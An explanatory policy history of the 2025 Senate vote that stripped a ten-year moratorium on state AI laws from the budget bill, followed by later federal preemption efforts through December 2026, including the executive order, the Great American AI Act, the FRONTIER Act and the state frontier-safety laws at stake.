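The Senate spent Monday and that night in a vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before it passes a reconciliation bill. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the compromise on Monday evening, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state laws.

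Cruz did not give up at once. "The night is young," he told the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. But when the provision came up on the floor, he called up the compromise, said it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and withdrew it. He then suggested a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban, since many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter.

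Cruz blamed the collapse on "outside interests", naming China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical left-wing groups", among others. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors.

The full text of Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, was "Strike section 40012." She asked for a recorded vote instead of a voice vote, which would not have shown how each senator voted. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1, with Cruz voting in favor.

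News reports differ on who sponsored the amendment. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) lists Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, alongside Blackburn. According to the official record, Blackburn offered it for herself and Cantwell. The Congressional Record lists three later cosponsors: Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the only Republican besides Blackburn. Markey's name may have come from the separate amendment he and Cantwell had filed earlier.

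The record dates the whole overnight session June 30 and gives no time for the vote. WCCB Charlotte reports that the vote took place after 4 a.m. on July 1, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) gives the time as around 4:30.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against Blackburn's amendment. He had announced on Sunday that he would not run again, and said this left him free to vote as he saw fit. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was opposing all amendments on principle. He voted against the three amendments that had roll calls just before Blackburn's and the two just after it, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since most Republicans also opposed all five. His vote may therefore not mean that he supported the ban.

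Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Because the bill no longer contained the moratorium, Greene did not have to act on her threat. The House passed the same text on July 3 and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

### What the margin measured

After the vote, the Tech Oversight Project presented the result as a measure of opposition to the technology industry. Haworth said it showed that Congress "will overwhelmingly choose to take on Big Tech's biggest harms" when it gets to vote on them. But the counts from the days before suggest that the contest was much closer.

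On June 27 The Texas Tribune reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats appeared ready to remove the ban, and named four Republicans as leading opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Rand Paul of Kentucky. With every Democrat, the four would have had 51 votes, a bare majority.

The compromise took Blackburn out of that group and left 50, one vote short, because an amendment fails on a tie. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists three other amendments that the Senate rejected 50–50 in the same session. Murkowski might have been the 51st vote, but her support for removing the original ban doesn't show how she would have voted on the compromise.

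Even after Blackburn withdrew, Areas Munhoz counted only three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. If that count was right, Cruz could still have saved the moratorium by keeping every other Republican's vote. Davis insisted there were more than three, and Cruz gave up, which suggests he had come to agree.

By the final vote, Cruz, the ban's sponsor, had withdrawn the compromise and asked the Senate to remove the provision, so the vote was no longer a contest over the ban. A Republican who voted no would have been defending a ten-year ban that Cruz no longer defended and many Republican governors opposed. Trump had not publicly demanded that the Senate keep it, although his technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had supported it, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported.

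The amendment was also the only one that night to pass on a recorded vote without Vance's tie-breaking vote. The collapse of the deal explains most of the margin, so the 99–1 vote is not evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Opposition to the moratorium was probably large enough to win narrowly once Blackburn had rejoined it.

### Why Blackburn changed her mind

If the outcome depended on the deal, whoever persuaded Blackburn to abandon the deal has the strongest claim to have influenced the outcome. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) makes the case for the advocacy groups. Their warnings that the whole broadband fund was at risk had brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. When the compromise appeared, they quickly attacked it as a loophole that would take away Tennessee's protections for children and artists, and Blackburn then backed out. The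 order of events fits this account, but the article includes nothing from Blackburn or her staff about which objections mattered.

Other accounts give conservatives more of the credit. The Associated Press described a "relentless campaign" by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and social groups. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the compromise failed after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Davis, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, attributed the victory to his own organization, the Article III Project, and to Bannon's program. He said that Google and Meta had the ban "in the bag" on Monday morning until the two intervened, according to The Dallas Express.

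Adam Thierer, who first proposed a moratorium and had less reason to flatter the moratorium's opponents, told the Associated Press that Republican hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". That helps explain why the party split, but not why one senator changed position on a particular day.

Blackburn's own statements leave unclear which side influenced her. On the floor, she said she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and she mentioned House members who had raised concerns. She did not name any advocacy group, but her written statement emphasized children and artists, as the advocacy groups had. Those groups and Bannon's allies had both told her within a day that the exemptions contained a loophole, so the effect of that objection cannot be attributed to one side. The best-documented contact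 with her office is direct pressure from Bannon's circle.

In its newsletter, the Tech Oversight Project credited others with the result. It first thanked Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey for the amendment and for gathering votes. It then credited more than 260 state lawmakers, split evenly between the parties, as well as attorneys general, civil rights organizations, unions and faith leaders. For the "crucial final hours", it singled out the Internet Accountability Project, a watchdog with ties to Trump's movement, whose members had been phoning conservative lawmakers. This account is more believable than Davis's because it gives credit to people outside the Tech Oversight Project, including conservatives with whom the group had little else in common. However, it offers no evidence of which senators they persuaded.

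## Later attempts to block state AI laws, July 2025 to December 2026

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House proposed a way to pressure states without a vote in Congress. Its AI Action Plan, announced on July 23, 2025, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding funds and keep AI-related money from states with "burdensome" rules. The plan did not block any state laws, and it left agencies to decide which rules were burdensome. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" rules.

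The Tech Oversight Project quoted both passages in its newsletter and called them a contradiction meant to discourage states from legislating. It argued that large states could go without the money more easily than small, conservative ones, so the condition would work as a "Red State AI moratorium". Demand Progress and 142 other groups wrote to Trump in protest. Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) wrongly states that both chambers had voted overwhelmingly against the moratorium. The Senate had, but the House had passed it. The condition remained a recommendation until December, when an executive order applied a similar one to broadband money.

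### The defense bill

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that House Republicans were considering adding a ban to another bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, but the bill needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Republicans could not have passed a ban without Democratic votes.

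The Punchbowl article, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), called the plan a "really big lift" because it depended on some of the same members who had helped to remove the moratorium. Some supporters of preemption now thought that a new proposal should spare more state laws or include federal standards. Moderate Democrats were interested in a federal AI law that overrode state laws, but not in pausing state laws without a federal one. Above the article, Haworth said that "nothing has fundamentally changed" since the Senate vote, but the article suggests that the terms of a possible deal had begun to change.

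The group was also one of more than 250 organizations that Demand Progress brought together to sign a letter against the plan. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth among the other signers. Issue One reports that its advocacy arm got thousands of constituents to contact Congress, and that the push for the ban stalled after opposition from both parties. Congress left the ban out of the bill. Opponents had an easier task than in June because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate.

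### The executive order and its results

A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 20, during the dispute over the defense bill. The White House then apparently paused it while Congress tried again to block state laws, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on December 11.

A president cannot override state law by executive order because only Congress can preempt it, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains. Trump's order instead directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for the "non-deployment" part of their BEAD money, which is left after they have paid for building networks (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy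 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The moratorium would have stopped enforcement by itself, but under the order a state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it or the legislature changes or repeals it.

When the draft leaked, Haworth said it would create a "taxpayer-funded death panel" to decide "whether kids live or die" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). This was badly exaggerated, since the panel in the draft would have chosen which state laws to challenge. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on child safety laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. After the signing, Haworth made a more useful argument, predicting that Democratic states would keep regulating AI while Republican states fell behind (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

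Events have partly supported her. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In Utah, however, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models) died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia later unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

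Colorado retreated the most. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's broad 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. The new law, signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits don't fully explain the retreat, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the executive order.

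On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law could implicitly preempt an AI law like Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department also supported xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The technology can produce such images of children as well as adults, so the filing is hard to reconcile with Sacks's assurance. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress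 passed a law.

### A better poll and a super PAC

In January 2026, the Tech Oversight Project released a Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters, conducted December 17 to 19, 2025. Of those surveyed, 57% wanted states to be able to make their own AI rules, 24% wanted to prohibit them from doing so, and 18% were not sure. The group's June 2025 poll had not included a question about the moratorium.

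The poll question gave a reason for each answer, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*: state rules would address local needs and concerns, while a prohibition would spare companies a patchwork of laws. That wording was fairly balanced, but the Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported the result as opposition to preemption in general, even though the question did not offer a federal standard in place of the state laws, an option that had been popular in TechNet's 2025 survey. The new poll also undercut Haworth's claim, made the week before the survey, that the executive order put Trump at odds with "over two-thirds of Americans".

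In April the group examined the funding of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Leading the Future had announced $15 million in new fundraising, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026) found in federal filings that all of it came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC had transferred $10 million to two subsidiaries and $3 million to a third, previously unreported one in Florida. Haworth blamed "Big Tech CEOs", though the two donors she had identified were investors.

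The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked Democratic members of Congress, including Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, to disavow endorsements from the super PAC Leading the Future. Less than two months later, Subramanyam joined in releasing the most serious preemption proposal since the moratorium. The endorsement is not evidence that the super PAC caused him to support the proposal.

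### The Great American AI Act

The White House had asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium a year earlier, and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

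The moratorium had also covered state laws on how people use AI. The draft exempts laws on use or deployment, along with general laws and common law remedies, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft would therefore have left in place Illinois's law on how employers use AI in hiring, which the moratorium would probably have blocked.

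In exchange, companies with over $500 million in revenue that develop frontier models would have had to:

- publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- hire licensed independent auditors.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

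The moratorium had included no such exchange. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that the industry had created distrust by first demanding a ban without offering federal rules, which made later negotiations harder. Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He noted that under Illinois's new audit law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the standards for auditors are vague, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The federal government could license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. It could also set a minimum quality for safety documents, which would address cases like xAI's, where the company was able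 to comply with California's law by publishing a cursory one.

Bullock nevertheless thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption was too broad. A state law forbidding chatbots to have sexual conversations with children would survive if a company could comply by adding a filter to a finished model, because the law would then concern deployment. But if the only workable solution were to retrain the model, the company could argue that the state was really regulating development. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect. The Supreme Court had done so in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state regulate in that way.

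The Tech Oversight Project made the same objection in its June newsletter, *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record*, which warned that companies would challenge chatbot safety rules by presenting them as rules on development. This warning was more precise than most of the group's statements about the moratorium. Haworth overstated the case when she said that the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), because the draft offered much on catastrophic risk. She was closer to the truth on child safety, since the draft could have voided state laws and, as Bullock noted, had no child safety provisions of its own.

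The newsletter also publicized a poll in the two sponsors' districts. Majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk, but the newsletter did not include the poll's wording or the number of people polled.

Others organized much of the opposition, as they had in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, opposing preemption, and helped write a letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the draft a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice,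 a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

### Federal law after the midterms

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four cosponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says laws protecting minors would remain, which answered one of the main objections to the June draft. It also says the clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe.

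In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill but named no organization. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

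Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Two weeks later Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The Tech Oversight Project had asked for much the same in June, when it wrote that Congress should "raise the floor". This distinction could be difficult to apply. If a state law required more frequent audits than federal law but let companies keep the results secret, a court would have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

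As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass in the remaining weeks of the current Congress, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that differing state laws will persist after the midterms but says a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto a federal standard.

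### State laws that the moratorium could have blocked

Meanwhile, states have continued to adopt AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

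| Law | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers publish summaries of their training data | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, among other things | In force since January 2026 |
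| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

The House version of the moratorium would probably have blocked enforcement of all five laws, except any provisions with criminal penalties, because the laws impose requirements on AI that do not apply to other technology. The effect of the later Senate versions is harder to judge, because a state might have been able to keep its laws by turning down the new broadband money.
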